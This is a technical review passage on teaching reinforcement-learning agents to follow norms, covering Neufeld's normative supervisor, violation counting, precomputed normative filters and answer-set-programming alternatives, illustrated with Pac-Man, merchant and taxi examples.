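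The ordinary network also failed, so the norms cannot be the whole explanation. It reached 68.2% after 54,000 training games, and more training brought no significant improvement. Schiehl points to the network's design and settings, and he had only enough computing power to try a few alternatives.

One of those settings, the tolerance for the normative reward, seems suspect. According to the thesis, it rose from 0.1 to 1 during training. A single violation carries a penalty of 1, so by the end an agent with accurate estimates could treat an action that breaks one norm as equal to an action that breaks none, and choose between them by task reward. This could explain the rising violations in the larger maze, but it doesn't fit the results in the small maze, where the agents using networks had the same tolerance and ate almost no ghosts.

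After training on only 300 games in the same full-sized maze, Neufeld's weighted-sum agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. A person had chosen its features for the game, such as the number of ghosts nearby, while Schiehl's networks had to learn what mattered from a map of the maze.

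## Conflicting norms and obligations that follow a violation

A yes-or-no penalty is the same whether an action violates one norm or five. This is harmless while a compliant action is available. But in a normative deadlock, where every available action violates some norm, all actions receive the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer the mildest violation. The problem is worst for contrary-to-duty obligations, because they apply only when the agent is already violating another norm.

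### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld demonstrated the problem in 2024 with a merchant who carries goods to market. The merchant earns rewards for extracting, picking up and delivering wood and ore. Every move must bring it closer to the market, so it cannot turn back when it meets an obstacle. If bandits attack, it can end the attack by fighting them or unloading its goods, but trying to escape often fails.

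The "pacifist" norms tell the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, and to negotiate if bandits attack it in one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ban}: &\quad \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{at\_danger} \\
\text{fallback}: &\quad \textit{at\_danger}, \textit{attacked} \Rightarrow_O \textit{negotiate} \\
\text{unloading}: &\quad \textit{unload}, \textit{attacked} \rightarrow_C \textit{negotiate}
\end{aligned}
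$$

The 2024 paper also writes the ban informally as O(at_danger | ⊤), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. This formula literally obliges the merchant to enter dangerous areas. It must be a misprint, because the rule beside it contains ¬*at_danger*, and Neufeld's dissertation gives the same norm as a prohibition, F(at_danger | ⊤).

The map has two dangerous areas. The merchant has to pass through one and can avoid the other, but it earns more by going through both. A pacifist merchant should therefore unload its goods in the unavoidable area and go around the other one.

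After training with NGRL, the merchant took the right route but fought the bandits. The prover's conclusions show why:

| Action during the attack | Violations | Number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | *at_danger*, ¬*negotiate* | 2 | −1 |
| Unload | *at_danger* | 1 | −1 |

Both actions end the attack in one step and lead to the same number of violating steps later, so they have the same Q_𝒩. The task reward then determines the choice, and it is higher for fighting because the merchant keeps its goods.

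DDL itself handles this case well, deriving both the ban and the duty to negotiate, since neither consequent negates the other. It also handles the gentle murder paradox. From $\Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{kill}$ and $\textit{kill} \Rightarrow_O \textit{gentle}$, the prover derives that a killer has violated a prohibition and ought to be gentle. It never derives a duty to kill, because obligations do not carry over through counts-as rules.

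Some other logics treat the primary obligation differently. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which a manager ought to review a budget, and ought not to submit it for approval if she does not review it. For such cases, the logic requires the obligations it derives from rules to be consistent with the facts. This is a reasonable way to decide what the manager should do next, but a penalty depends on finding an obligation and a fact that contradicts it.

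The original supervisor could enforce a contrary-to-duty obligation in a trained agent. In one recorded state of vegan Pac-Man, every action risked eating a ghost and all received the same score. When Neufeld added the rule that Pac-Man must stand still if he eats a ghost, stopping became the only recommended action. NGRL lost this ability because it reduced the prover's output to a single yes or no.

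### Counting violations

Neufeld's remedy is to keep the number of violations as well. The violation counting function is

$$VC_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) = |viol(s,a)|$$

where viol(s, a) is the set of violations from the 2024 definition. Counting them needs no extra run of SPINdle, because the same list of conclusions determines the penalty. During training, the agent stores the count for each state and action alongside its two Q-functions.

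The agent then chooses an action in three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{norm}}(s) &= \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A(s)} Q_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) \\
A_{\text{viol}}(s) &= \operatorname*{argmin}_{a \in A_{\text{norm}}(s)} VC_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) \\
A_{\text{opt}}(s) &= \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A_{\text{viol}}(s)} Q_x(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent keeps the actions with the best normative Q-value (Q_𝒩), narrows them to those with the fewest violations, and then to those with the highest task value. If several remain, it picks one at random. In the unavoidable area, fighting and unloading tie for the best Q_𝒩, but unloading has fewer violations, so the merchant unloads.

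With this policy, the merchant behaved exactly as the norms require. It unloaded in the unavoidable area and went round the other.

The count comes after Q_𝒩 because it covers only the current step. An agent that minimised the count first would take any action that is compliant now, even if it led to several violations later. Neufeld tested this with a map containing four dangerous areas. After the unavoidable one, the merchant can enter a second area or comply by going round it, but going round forces it through two more. The trained merchant entered the second area and so avoided the two later ones. It also unloaded its goods whenever bandits attacked.

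This choice depends on the discount factor and the distances. If we count each area as one violation and set γ = 0.9, violations four and six steps later have a combined weight of 0.66 + 0.53 = 1.19. This is more than the weight of 1 for a violation now, so entering is better. If the two areas are seven and nine steps away, their combined weight is 0.87, and the merchant would go round the second area and break the ban twice.

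The results illustrate how the method works on two small maps. They do not measure how often it works, because the dissertation's version of the game has no randomness and a trained merchant therefore plays each map the same way every time.

Entering a dangerous area is also a violation under these norms even if the merchant negotiates afterwards. Under the other reading of contrary-to-duty obligations, negotiating would make up for the breach. The defeater $\textit{negotiate} \leadsto_O \textit{at\_danger}$ would not fully express that reading, because it lifts the ban only while the merchant negotiates. The attack ends when the merchant unloads, and the ban applies again during the step the merchant then needs to leave the area. To keep the ban lifted for that step, the labels would have to record that the merchant has already negotiated.

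### Fewer bad steps or fewer violations

The three-step policy puts Q_𝒩 first, so it is maximally compliant and, like any such policy, minimises the discounted number of non-compliant steps. Neufeld calls this number the expected non-compliance count:

$$ENCC(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\bigl(1 - compl(s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

Here compl is 1 if the action taken at step t violates no norm and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds the same amount for a step with one violation as for a step with ten, although the paper describes the result as an expected count of violations.

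The cases below are analysis based on the definitions, and Neufeld did not test them. Suppose the merchant carries both ore and wood, and handing them over takes two steps, each of which counts as negotiating. Suppose also that a further norm forbids fighting. The merchant can end the attack in either of these ways:

| Option | Violations at each step | Discounted non-compliant steps | Discounted violations |
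|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hand over ore, then wood | 1, 1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

Fighting breaks the ban on dangerous areas, the duty to negotiate and the ban on fighting, all in one step. Handing over the goods breaks only the ban on dangerous areas, but breaks it twice. Leaving the area takes a further step in either case, which does not change the ranking. Fighting has the better Q_𝒩, so the policy rules out handing over the goods before comparing the number of violations. The merchant therefore fights, which counting violations was meant to prevent. More generally, the agent meets a contrary-to-duty obligation only if doing so takes no more non-compliant steps, after discounting, than ignoring it.

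The count also leaves out future violations. Suppose two roads each lead through one dangerous area, equally far away. On one road the bandits accept goods, but on the other the merchant has to fight them. At the fork, both turns have the same Q_𝒩, because each leads to the same number of non-compliant steps. Both also have a count of 0, because no violation has happened yet. The merchant then chooses based on the task reward, and may take the road where it will have to break two norms at once.

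A penalty of −1 for each violation, which Schiehl used in 2023, would solve both problems. Q_𝒩 would then estimate the discounted number of violations, and the merchant would hand over its goods. Neufeld decided against graded penalties because the designer would again have to find suitable magnitudes. That is a reasonable objection if some norms are to weigh more than others, but it has little force against a plain count, because scaling all the penalties equally still does not change which policy is best on the norms. Violation counting already treats all violations in a step as equally serious, so a plain count would make no new assumption about their relative weight.

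### What counts as one violation

Both methods depend on the number of violations, which changes with the wording of the norms. If traffic law and a company's policy both forbid *speeding*, a driver who speeds commits one violation, because both norms concern the same literal. If the company instead forbids *recklessness* and defines speeding as reckless, the same driver commits two violations.

The wording of a norm can also change what the agent does. Suppose a hospital requires medical records to be delivered on time and to be secure, meaning both encrypted and sealed. A robot can deliver a record on time without either protection, or late with both. Each option produces one violation, so if they tie on Q_𝒩, the robot chooses by task reward. Now suppose the hospital replaces the security rule with two duties, to encrypt records and to seal them. Together these require the same thing as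 before, but the unprotected delivery now produces two violations, so the robot delivers the record late.

The original supervisor's score, which counted rules, had a similar weakness that a designer can exploit. In one test in Neufeld's dissertation, the norms forbade Pac-Man to eat any ghost, and an additional norm forbade him to eat the blue one, so eating the blue ghost broke two norms and counted as worse. In 1,000 games with online checking, he ate 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones, compared with 20 orange and 23 blue without the additional norm. Both blue ghosts had trapped him in the dead end, where he had no orange ghost to eat instead.

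Counting literals would preserve this effect if the counts-as norms keep their natural form, because *eat_blue* and *eat_ghost* are different literals. Repeating the general ban would add nothing. Either way, the designer is using extra norms as crude weights, and someone who later removes norms that seem redundant would change the agent's priorities.

### Learning what to do in a deadlock

An agent has to experience deadlocks during training to learn which ones to avoid and how to behave in the others. Neufeld first tried a method without penalties, in which the supervisor removed non-compliant actions during training. In a deadlock, the supervisor had to allow the least bad action, which in Pac-Man could earn the agent 200 points for eating a ghost. In the full-sized maze, an agent trained this way and tested without the supervisor ate 1,531 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 1,740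 for an agent with no norms. Neufeld attributes the failure to deadlocks, in which the agent was still rewarded for behaviour the norms were meant to prevent.

NGRL penalises every action in a deadlock, but violation counting adds something only when two actions have exactly the same Q_𝒩. The true values for fighting and unloading are equal, while the agent's estimates may not be. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and no later violations follow. After n tries, the estimate for either action is

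$$Q_{\mathcal{N}} = -(1 - 0.5^{\,n})$$

If the merchant has fought 10 times and unloaded 12 times, the estimates are −0.9990 for fighting and −0.9998 for unloading. Fighting has the slightly higher estimate only because the merchant has fought less often, so the policy mistakenly discards unloading without using the count.

In the merchant game, the same action always has the same result, and thousands of training games give the estimates time to settle. Neufeld reports that the two values were identical. Exact ties are much less likely in Pac-Man, where the ghosts move at random and each estimate comes from a different sample of their movements. Schiehl's tolerance, which treats nearly equal values as equal, would let the count affect the agent's choice, but it would also make the agent ignore small, real differences in risk.

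Violation counting does not help with actions that the agent has never tried. These actions already looked lawful under plain NGRL, and Neufeld points out that their violation counts also stay at 0. Large environments contain many such actions. The usual remedy is function approximation, but Neufeld did not find a way to combine it with violation counting.

A trained agent may also rarely reach the states in which a contrary-to-duty obligation applies, so ordinary test games provide little evidence of how it would behave there. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) offers a way round this. It uses a different deontic logic, in which an agent's duties depend on the rewards it can expect. In one example, an agent has a duty to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground, it acquires a duty to return to the start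 with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. To check this second duty, the researchers force the agent north and verify whether the duty holds in the resulting state. A designer could test a merchant the same way, by placing it in a dangerous area and observing whether it unloads.

The stored counts can also help an auditor after training. Neufeld suggests running the supervisor whenever the agent chooses an action with a count above 0. The supervisor would then check every action available in that state and record how many violations each would have caused. This takes much less computation than running the prover at every step, but it misses violations by actions whose counts are wrongly 0.

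### Which conflicts a ranking settles

The superiority relation removes a violation altogether, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation leaves the original violation in place. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* gives an example in which you ought not to kill a dog called Fido, but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. The second norm overrides the first, so killing Fido during the attack is not a violation. The obligation to murder gently if you murder is contrary-to-duty, so a person who murders gently still violates the norm against murder.

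It is not always obvious whether a norm applies after another norm has been violated or makes an exception to it. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) illustrates the difference with a norm that forbids fences. If another norm requires any fence to be white, a white fence is still a violation, though a milder one. If the other norm requires a white fence around a house on a cliff, the fence is an exception there. Many logics let more specific norms override more general ones automatically, and the paper warns that this can interfere with the possibility of violating a norm at all. In DDL, the designer has to declare which rule is stronger instead, and the declaration only affects rules with opposite consequents.

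This restriction determines which conflicts a ranking can settle. Neufeld's dissertation distinguishes direct conflicts, in which one norm requires what another forbids, from indirect ones, in which the norms require different things that cannot both happen. One of its examples is a person who has promised to wait at home for a friend but has to take a child to hospital. The duty to wait is $\Rightarrow_O \textit{home}$. The emergency duty could be $\textit{emergency} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{home}$ or $\textit{emergency} \Rightarrow_O \textit{hospital}$, with a definition under which being at the hospital counts as not being at home. The violations are:

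| Emergency duty | Ranked above waiting? | If the person stays | If the person goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave home | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Leave home | No | 0 | 0 |
| Be at the hospital | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Be at the hospital | No | 1 | 1 |

When the duty is written as "leave home", the ranking gives the right answer. Without a ranking, the two duties cancel out, and the agent receives no penalty whatever it does. When the duty is written as "be at the hospital", the ranking has no effect, because *home* and *hospital* are different propositions. The prover derives both duties, so the agent must violate one. It has no normative reason to choose the hospital, although everyone would agree that the child matters more. An agent in training would learn to avoid this situation but not the unranked "leave home" conflict, even though both describe the same predicament.

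Neufeld acknowledges that the superiority relation cannot resolve such practical dilemmas and suggests weighted violations as an extension. Within DDL, the designer can turn the indirect conflict into a direct one by adding the defeater $\textit{emergency} \leadsto_O \neg\textit{home}$. This blocks the duty to wait, so going to hospital becomes fully compliant. But the designer has to anticipate every pair of duties that might conflict, and 20 duties form 190 pairs.

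Neufeld tested a direct conflict between ranked norms in a version of Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts but obliges Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost whenever one is in range, with the obligation taking priority. The dissertation reports that Pac-Man won 89.3% of 1,000 games, with an average score of 1,343.5, and ate no blue ghosts. It also reports that he ate only 34 orange ghosts, which looks like an error because the vegetarian agent, which was free to eat orange ghosts, ate 790 of them and had almost exactly the same score. The vegan agent, which ate very few, scored about 130 points less. The results therefore support the claim that Pac-Man avoided eating blue ghosts, but they are not reliable evidence that he met his obligation to eat orange ones.

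Even when a ranking gives the right verdict, it may create a bad incentive. In 2022 Neufeld pointed out that an agent that obeys the stronger of two conflicting norms receives no penalty, so it has no reason to avoid the conflict. That seems fair to a parent who has to speed because a child is dying, but less fair if the agent caused the conflict, for instance by making two promises it could not both keep. Neufeld suggests that such an agent might deserve some penalty whatever it does. The supervisor cannot distinguish these cases on its own, because its theory describes only the current state and action, not how the agent got there.

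## The cost of calling a prover and how to compute verdicts in advance

The supervisor's theory covers only one state and one action, so each run of the prover (a query) is short. But training needs a query at every step of every episode (one play of the game from start to finish). In 2024, Neufeld therefore proposed computing all the verdicts in advance and storing them in a table called the normative filter.

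### The cost of one query

Query time grows linearly with the size of the theory. In the vegan Pac-Man tests, the theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and Neufeld's dissertation reports that SPINdle took 1.1 ms on average and 97 ms at most. The fallback for states with no compliant action took 45.6 ms on average. It runs the prover once more for each action, but Pac-Man has at most five actions, so most of that time was probably spent on other work, such as reading the prover's log.

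Adding actions makes the theory larger even if the norms stay the same. Five actions need 20 non-concurrence rules, and 100 actions need 9,900. Under the 2024 definition of a violation, the action taken is a fact, and only the rules that start from it can apply. With 100 actions, a designer could therefore keep only those 99 rules.

Legal codes would produce much larger theories. Lam and Governatori, in *The making of SPINdle*, state that the prover can handle theories with over a million rules. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Houdini (unchained)*, measured its speed on up to 10,000 rules and compared it with Houdini, their own reasoner for defeasible logic. They used an ordinary desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The mean times per theory were:

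| Rules | Antecedents per rule | SPINdle, reasoning only | SPINdle, with loading | Houdini, reasoning only | Houdini, with loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 17 ms | 76 ms | 5 ms | 47 ms |
| 10,000 | 8 | 78 ms | 433 ms | 7 ms | 128 ms |
| 10,000 | 40 | 110 ms | 1,168 ms | 29 ms | 666 ms |

SPINdle took only about 4.5 times as long to reason about ten times as many rules, so fixed overhead still matters at this size. Loading the theory took several times longer than reasoning about it.

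In a second experiment, Cristani and colleagues used 10,000 rules throughout and varied the starting facts at random. They designed it with legal use in mind, where the rules are the law and the facts are the events it governs. Reasoning took SPINdle 68 ms on average and Houdini 5 ms. Including loading, the averages were 350 ms for SPINdle and 88 ms for Houdini.

These figures are only a rough guide to real law, because a program generated the theories at random. Only about one rule in 400 had an opposing rule in the first experiment, and none did in the second, so the tests barely covered the conflicts and exceptions that defeasible logic is designed to handle. The theories also contained no obligations, because Houdini did not yet support them. A designer could work around this limitation by rewriting each obligation as an ordinary literal, as in the argument for the linear bound. Cristani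 and colleagues mention that legal applications already use SPINdle, but give no timings for those applications.

### The cost of training

If training lasts E episodes of H steps on average, and a query takes c seconds, the prover adds

$$T_{\text{prover}} = E \cdot H \cdot c$$

to the training time. For a million steps, this comes to about 18 minutes at Pac-Man's 1.1 ms per query. At 68 ms it is 19 hours, and at 350 ms, if the program reloads the whole theory each time, it is four days. A linear-time prover can therefore still be too slow for training.

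Online compliance checking needs more queries per step under the 2024 definition, because the supervisor has to run the prover once for every available action instead of once per state. With five actions and 68 ms per query, an agent would wait about a third of a second before each move, which is acceptable in a turn-based game but too slow for a moving car.

Many of these queries are repeats, because the prover's verdict depends only on the state's labels and the action, and many states have the same labels. A merchant under attack in a dangerous area violates the same norms regardless of which dangerous area it is in or whether it carries ore or wood.

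### Building the filter

Neufeld took the idea from shielding, a technique in which a program works out before training which actions could lead to an unsafe state, and then blocks them. A shield requires a simplified model of how the environment behaves. The filter requires only the norms, the actions and the vocabulary of the labelling function, because it judges one step at a time. The algorithm is short:

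1. Collect the propositions that the labelling function can output and that appear in at least one rule. Call this set AP_𝒩.
2. For every subset Γ of AP_𝒩 and every action a, build a theory in which the propositions in Γ are true, the others are false, and the agent takes action a.
3. Run SPINdle on the theory and count the violations.
4. Store the count under the pair (Γ, a).

During training, the program takes the labels of the current state, drops those that no norm mentions, and looks up the result:

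$$VC_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) = filter_{\mathcal{N}}(L(s) \cap AP_{\mathcal{N}},\, a)$$

A count above 0 means a penalty of −1. Online checking picks the actions with the lowest count, and NGRL with violation counting uses the count itself. The filter thus replaces the prover in all three methods and gives the same verdicts.

The pacifist merchant shows how small the table can be. The game has 38 labels, for things such as a tree to the north or ore in the inventory, but the norms mention only two of them, *at_danger* and *attacked*. *Negotiate* is not a label, because the prover derives it from the action. Working through the algorithm by hand gives four rows:

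| Labels | Fight | Unload | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *attacked* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *at_danger* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *at_danger*, *attacked* | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second row never occurs in the game, since bandits attack only in dangerous areas, but the algorithm computes it anyway.

A complete table also lets a designer inspect the norms before training. A row without a zero is a normative deadlock, so the last two rows show that the merchant cannot comply once it is in a dangerous area. An unexpected zero may mean that a rule is missing or a permission is too broad.

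The table also helps with actions the agent has never tried, because it has the right violation count for them from the start. The normative Q-value of an untried action would still begin at 0, but a designer could start it at −1 wherever the filter contains a violation.

### How much time it saves

Neufeld built the filter for the merchant in 484 ms and compared training times with the supervisor and with the filter. The last two columns here add the building time:

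| Episodes | Supervisor | Filter, training only | Filter, with building | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 ms | 3.34 ms | 487.34 ms | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 ms | 6.87 ms | 490.87 ms | 67% |
| 2,000 | 3,028.99 ms | 14.14 ms | 498.14 ms | 84% |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 ms | 20.85 ms | 504.85 ms | 89% |

Training alone became about 99.5% faster at every length. To find the break-even point, divide the building time by the time saved per episode:

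$$\frac{484}{(732.62 - 3.34)/500} \approx 332$$

The filter therefore pays for itself after about 330 episodes, and any longer training run is faster with it.

The absolute times are surprisingly low. With the supervisor, an episode took about 1.5 ms, little more than an average query took in Pac-Man, although the merchant acts many times per episode and each action needs a query. With the filter, an episode took less than 7 microseconds. The merchant has few norms, and its program may call SPINdle more efficiently, or the published training times may actually be in seconds. If they are in seconds, the filter would save more time within the first episode than it took to build. The percentage of training time saved would be the same either way.

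All these measurements come from one small game with three norms. The 99.5% saving also depends on the rest of the training being fast. Updating a table of Q-values takes almost no time, so the prover took up nearly all of the training time. If simulating the environment and updating the agent took 5 ms per step, removing a 1.1 ms query would cut training time by only 18%.

### Exponential growth

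For n relevant propositions, the algorithm makes

$$|Act| \cdot 2^{n}$$

queries, where |Act| is the number of actions. Every further proposition doubles the work. With five actions and 1.1 ms per query, the cost of building the filter is:

| Relevant propositions | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 5,120 | 6 seconds |
| 20 | 5.2 million | 1.6 hours |
| 30 | 5.4 billion | 68 days |
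| 40 | 5.5 trillion | 190 years |

The supervisor makes one query per training step, so building the filter is worthwhile only if it takes fewer queries than there are steps. For an agent with five actions and a million training steps, the limit is 17 propositions, because an eighteenth would raise the number of queries to 1.3 million. Encoding traffic law would quickly exceed this limit, since it requires propositions for lights, signs, lanes, pedestrians and the positions of other vehicles.

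### Keeping the table small

The algorithm already leaves out propositions that no norm mentions. For the merchant, this reduces the number of label sets from 2³⁸, about 275 billion, to four. Leaving out propositions helps less when the norms refer to most of what the agent can observe. In the full-sized Pac-Man maze, the first supervisor used the positions of the player and both ghosts. If each of the 220 cells has a separate proposition for each of the three characters, there are 660 propositions and about 10¹⁹⁸ subsets.

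Nearly all those subsets are impossible, because they put a character in several cells at once or in none. If each character is in one cell and each ghost is either scared or not, there are at most 220³ × 4, or about 43 million, label sets. Neufeld mentions excluding label sets that never occur, but leaves this step out of the algorithm for simplicity. Excluding them works best when propositions rule one another out. Ten speed bands, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, but a car is in only one band at a time.

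The designer has to know which combinations are impossible, and faulty sensors can still produce them. A broken traffic light might show red and green together. If the filter has no entry for that case, the program needs a fallback, such as calling the prover. If it treated missing entries as zero violations, the agent would not be penalized for violations in any combination the designer overlooked.

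Changing the labels can shrink the table much further. The vegan norms depend only on whether a move could lead to eating a scared ghost, not on exact positions. Five labels, one for each action, would therefore be enough, and the filter would need 2⁵ × 5 = 160 queries. Treating blue and orange ghosts differently would require ten labels and 5,120 queries. With either set of labels, however, the labelling function would define which moves risk eating a ghost, as the rules did before. If the designer went as far as adding a label for "this move is forbidden", the prover would have nothing left to work out.

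Another remedy is to store verdicts as the agent needs them. Neufeld's argument for the filter starts from the idea that the prover should never have to process the same theory twice. A program can enforce this directly with a cache by looking up the current labels and action and calling SPINdle only if no verdict is stored. The number of queries then cannot exceed the number of training steps or the number of combinations of labels and action that occur. For the merchant, the cache would leave out the row in which bandits attack outside a dangerous area. With 30 relevant propositions, an agent that meets 2,000 label sets in training would need at most 10,000 queries instead of 5.4 billion.

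A cache seems the better choice whenever the full table is slow to compute, although Neufeld's timings cover only the full table. But with a cache, nobody can check all the verdicts before training. An agent that uses online checking also needs the prover after training, because it may meet a new combination of labels and have to wait for the verdict. Combinations that never came up in training are missing from the cache, and they may include emergencies.

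### What the filter leaves unchanged

The filter needs a finite set of true-or-false labels. For example, a rule might require a car to keep a distance in metres of at least half its speed in kilometres per hour. Distance and speed are continuous, but the labelling function can compare them and output a single label, *too_close*. If other norms also refer to speed or distance, each threshold needs its own label, and the table grows again.

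When the norms change, the designer has to rebuild the filter and retrain any agent that learned from penalties. The table also stores only the number of violations, so it cannot show which norms an action breaks. It could store the set of violated literals instead without extra queries, since the prover's output already contains that set.

The filter does not make it easier to store the agent's Q-values. The merchant's filter has only four rows because its norms ignore most features of the game, but the merchant needs a separate Q-value for each action in every state to plan its route. A neural network could use the filter's verdicts as penalties, since a look-up works the same for any learner. Violation counting is harder to transfer, which Schiehl attributes to its reliance on TLQL, which does not work with function approximation. According to *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative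 Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), most methods for teaching agents norms were still designed for modest state spaces.

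## Answer set programming and argumentation in the prover's place

An NGRL agent's learning does not depend on defeasible logic. The agent receives only a number, so a designer could replace SPINdle with any reasoner that can determine whether an action breaks the norms. To do everything the supervisor does, the new reasoner must also rank the actions when none complies and leave a record that lets an auditor trace each verdict. Researchers have tried replacing SPINdle with answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming, and more recently with formal argumentation, which determines which claims hold up against counterarguments.

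### Answer sets and costs

An ASP rule looks like a DDL rule, but its conclusion can offer alternatives, and its conditions can include a lack of evidence:

$$a_1 \lor \dots \lor a_l \leftarrow b_1, \dots, b_n,\ \textit{not } c_1, \dots, \textit{not } c_m$$

If every b is true and nothing supports any of the c's, then at least one of the a's is true. The solver returns answer sets, each a consistent set of conclusions that satisfies all the rules and contains nothing they do not support. A program can have several answer sets or none, whereas a DDL theory always has a single list of conclusions.

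This helps when the camera cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist. The program has rules that the shape is one or the other and that the driver must stop for either. One answer set contains *pedestrian* and the other contains *cyclist*, but both contain the duty to stop, which DDL could not derive. ASP rules can also contain variables, so a designer can write one rule for all cyclists, though the solver still has to generate an instance of it for each cyclist.

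A rule with no conclusion is a constraint, and it eliminates every answer set in which its conditions hold. A weak constraint only makes such an answer set more costly:

$$:\sim b_1, \dots, b_n.\ [w:l]$$

Here w is the weight and l is the level of importance. The solver first minimises the total weight at the highest level and then uses the lower levels to break ties. Weak constraints suit norms because an agent that breaks a norm can do so in better or worse ways.

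### A dinner and an emergency

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, encode norms in this way. Their programs share a core that guesses, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent takes it. Ordinary constraints then eliminate answer sets in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to take an obligatory action or takes a forbidden one. An answer set therefore never contains a violated obligation. If the agent cannot comply with a norm, the answer set leaves out the obligation and incurs a cost for the omission.

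One of their test cases is Plato's dilemma, in which a woman has agreed to meet a friend for dinner but her child needs help in an emergency. Their method gives these constraints:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{child}: &\quad :\sim -O(\textit{help}),\ \textit{emergency}.\ [1:3] \\
\text{dinner}: &\quad :\sim -O(\textit{meet}).\ [1:2] \\
\text{clash}: &\quad \leftarrow \textit{Do}(\textit{help}),\ \textit{Do}(\textit{meet})
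\end{aligned}
$$

−O(*help*) means that the answer set does not make helping obligatory. The common core also charges 1 at level 1 for every obligation or prohibition, so that the solver does not invent unnecessary ones. The possible combinations of duties have these costs:

| Duties in the answer set | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help and meet | eliminated | eliminated | eliminated |
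| Help only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meet only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the second row has no cost at level 3, so the woman must help her child. A ranking in DDL did not settle the similar conflict between waiting at home and being at the hospital, because neither consequent negated the other. To settle such a conflict with levels, the designer only has to state that the two actions cannot both happen.

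The woman's choice still has a cost of 1 at level 2. If a supervisor used that cost as a penalty, an agent could learn not to make promises it might have to break, which a DDL ranking would not teach it.

Weights allow compromises within a level. If three minor duties have a weight of 1 each and a major duty has a weight of 3, breaking all three minor duties is as bad as breaking the major one. Neufeld proposed this kind of weighted violation as an extension to DDL. However, weights make every norm comparable with every other, and Hatschka and colleagues note that some normative systems may have optimal solutions that are inherently incomparable.

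Exceptions to a primary obligation need care when a contrary-to-duty obligation depends on it. In their version of the fence example, the ban on fences has an exception for cottages by the sea, and any forbidden fence must be white. Hatschka and colleagues had to add the seaside exception to the rule about colour as well as to the ban. Otherwise a perfectly legal seaside fence would still have to be white. DDL offers a neater solution, because obligations can be antecedents:

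$$O(\neg\textit{fence}), \textit{fence} \Rightarrow_O \textit{white}$$

By the sea, a defeater blocks the ban, so this rule does not apply either.

Hatschka and colleagues also used the ASP solver DLV in the Pac-Man supervisor. A vegan game took 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 10.1 for SPINdle, and the agent behaved much the same. If the SPINdle time comes from the earlier publication, as the other figures do, a different computer may explain some of the gap. DDL also has the better theoretical bound, which is linear, while an ASP solver has to search through combinations of guesses and can take exponential time in the worst case.

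Like the first DDL supervisor's theory, the Pac-Man program contained bans on moving towards scared ghosts instead of the ban on eating ghosts itself. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that even simple obligations can need many weak constraints. They expect more trouble with duties such as seeing to it that a child stays dry. To fulfil that duty, the agent must avoid splashing the child and also keep the child indoors when it is about to rain.

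### Explaining a detour to a passenger

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) replaces SPINdle with deolingo, an ASP solver with built-in obligations and prohibitions. Deolingo computes an answer set for each available action, and the program counts the unmet obligations and broken prohibitions in each set. Violated obligations stay in the answer set, so the count works like the one in Neufeld's earlier method.

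In both DDL and deolingo, an unmet obligation can trigger another rule. DDL needs a proof that the agent has not met the obligation, whereas deolingo only needs there to be no proof that the agent has met it. Neufeld and van Berkel use such rules for a taxi that has to reach safety in an emergency. A hurricane counts as an emergency, and being at the shelter counts as being safe. A taxi that is not yet safe has violated its duty, which creates a further duty to head towards safety. Similarly, a taxi with a passenger should be at the destination and, if it is not, must head towards it.

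In their example, a hurricane strikes while the passenger wants to go east to a hotel, and the shelter is to the west. Either direction produces three violations. Both leave the taxi not yet safe and not yet at the hotel. The third violation is not heading for the hotel if the taxi goes west, or not heading for safety if it goes east. The program breaks such ties by comparing the values behind the norms. The designer has ranked safety above duty to the passenger, so the taxi goes west.

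Neufeld and van Berkel created this tie by leaving out one of their norms, a permission not to be at the destination in an emergency. With that permission in force, going west would produce one violation and going east would produce two, so the values would not be needed.

If the passenger asks why the taxi went west, the program lists the facts, definitions, norms and number of violations for each direction. It then traces each obligation back to its source (a hurricane counts as an emergency, so the taxi must be at a safe place) and explains why the alternatives are worse. SPINdle's log also shows which rules applied, but it does not compare actions, and readers need some knowledge of the logic to follow it. The taxi's explanations are only as clear as the sentences the designer attached to the rules. Neufeld and van Berkel illustrate them with this one case and do not report whether passengers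 would understand them.

They did measure how the taxi behaved over 100 episodes after two million steps of training. The violations are averages:

| | Without the narrator | With the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not safe in an emergency | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

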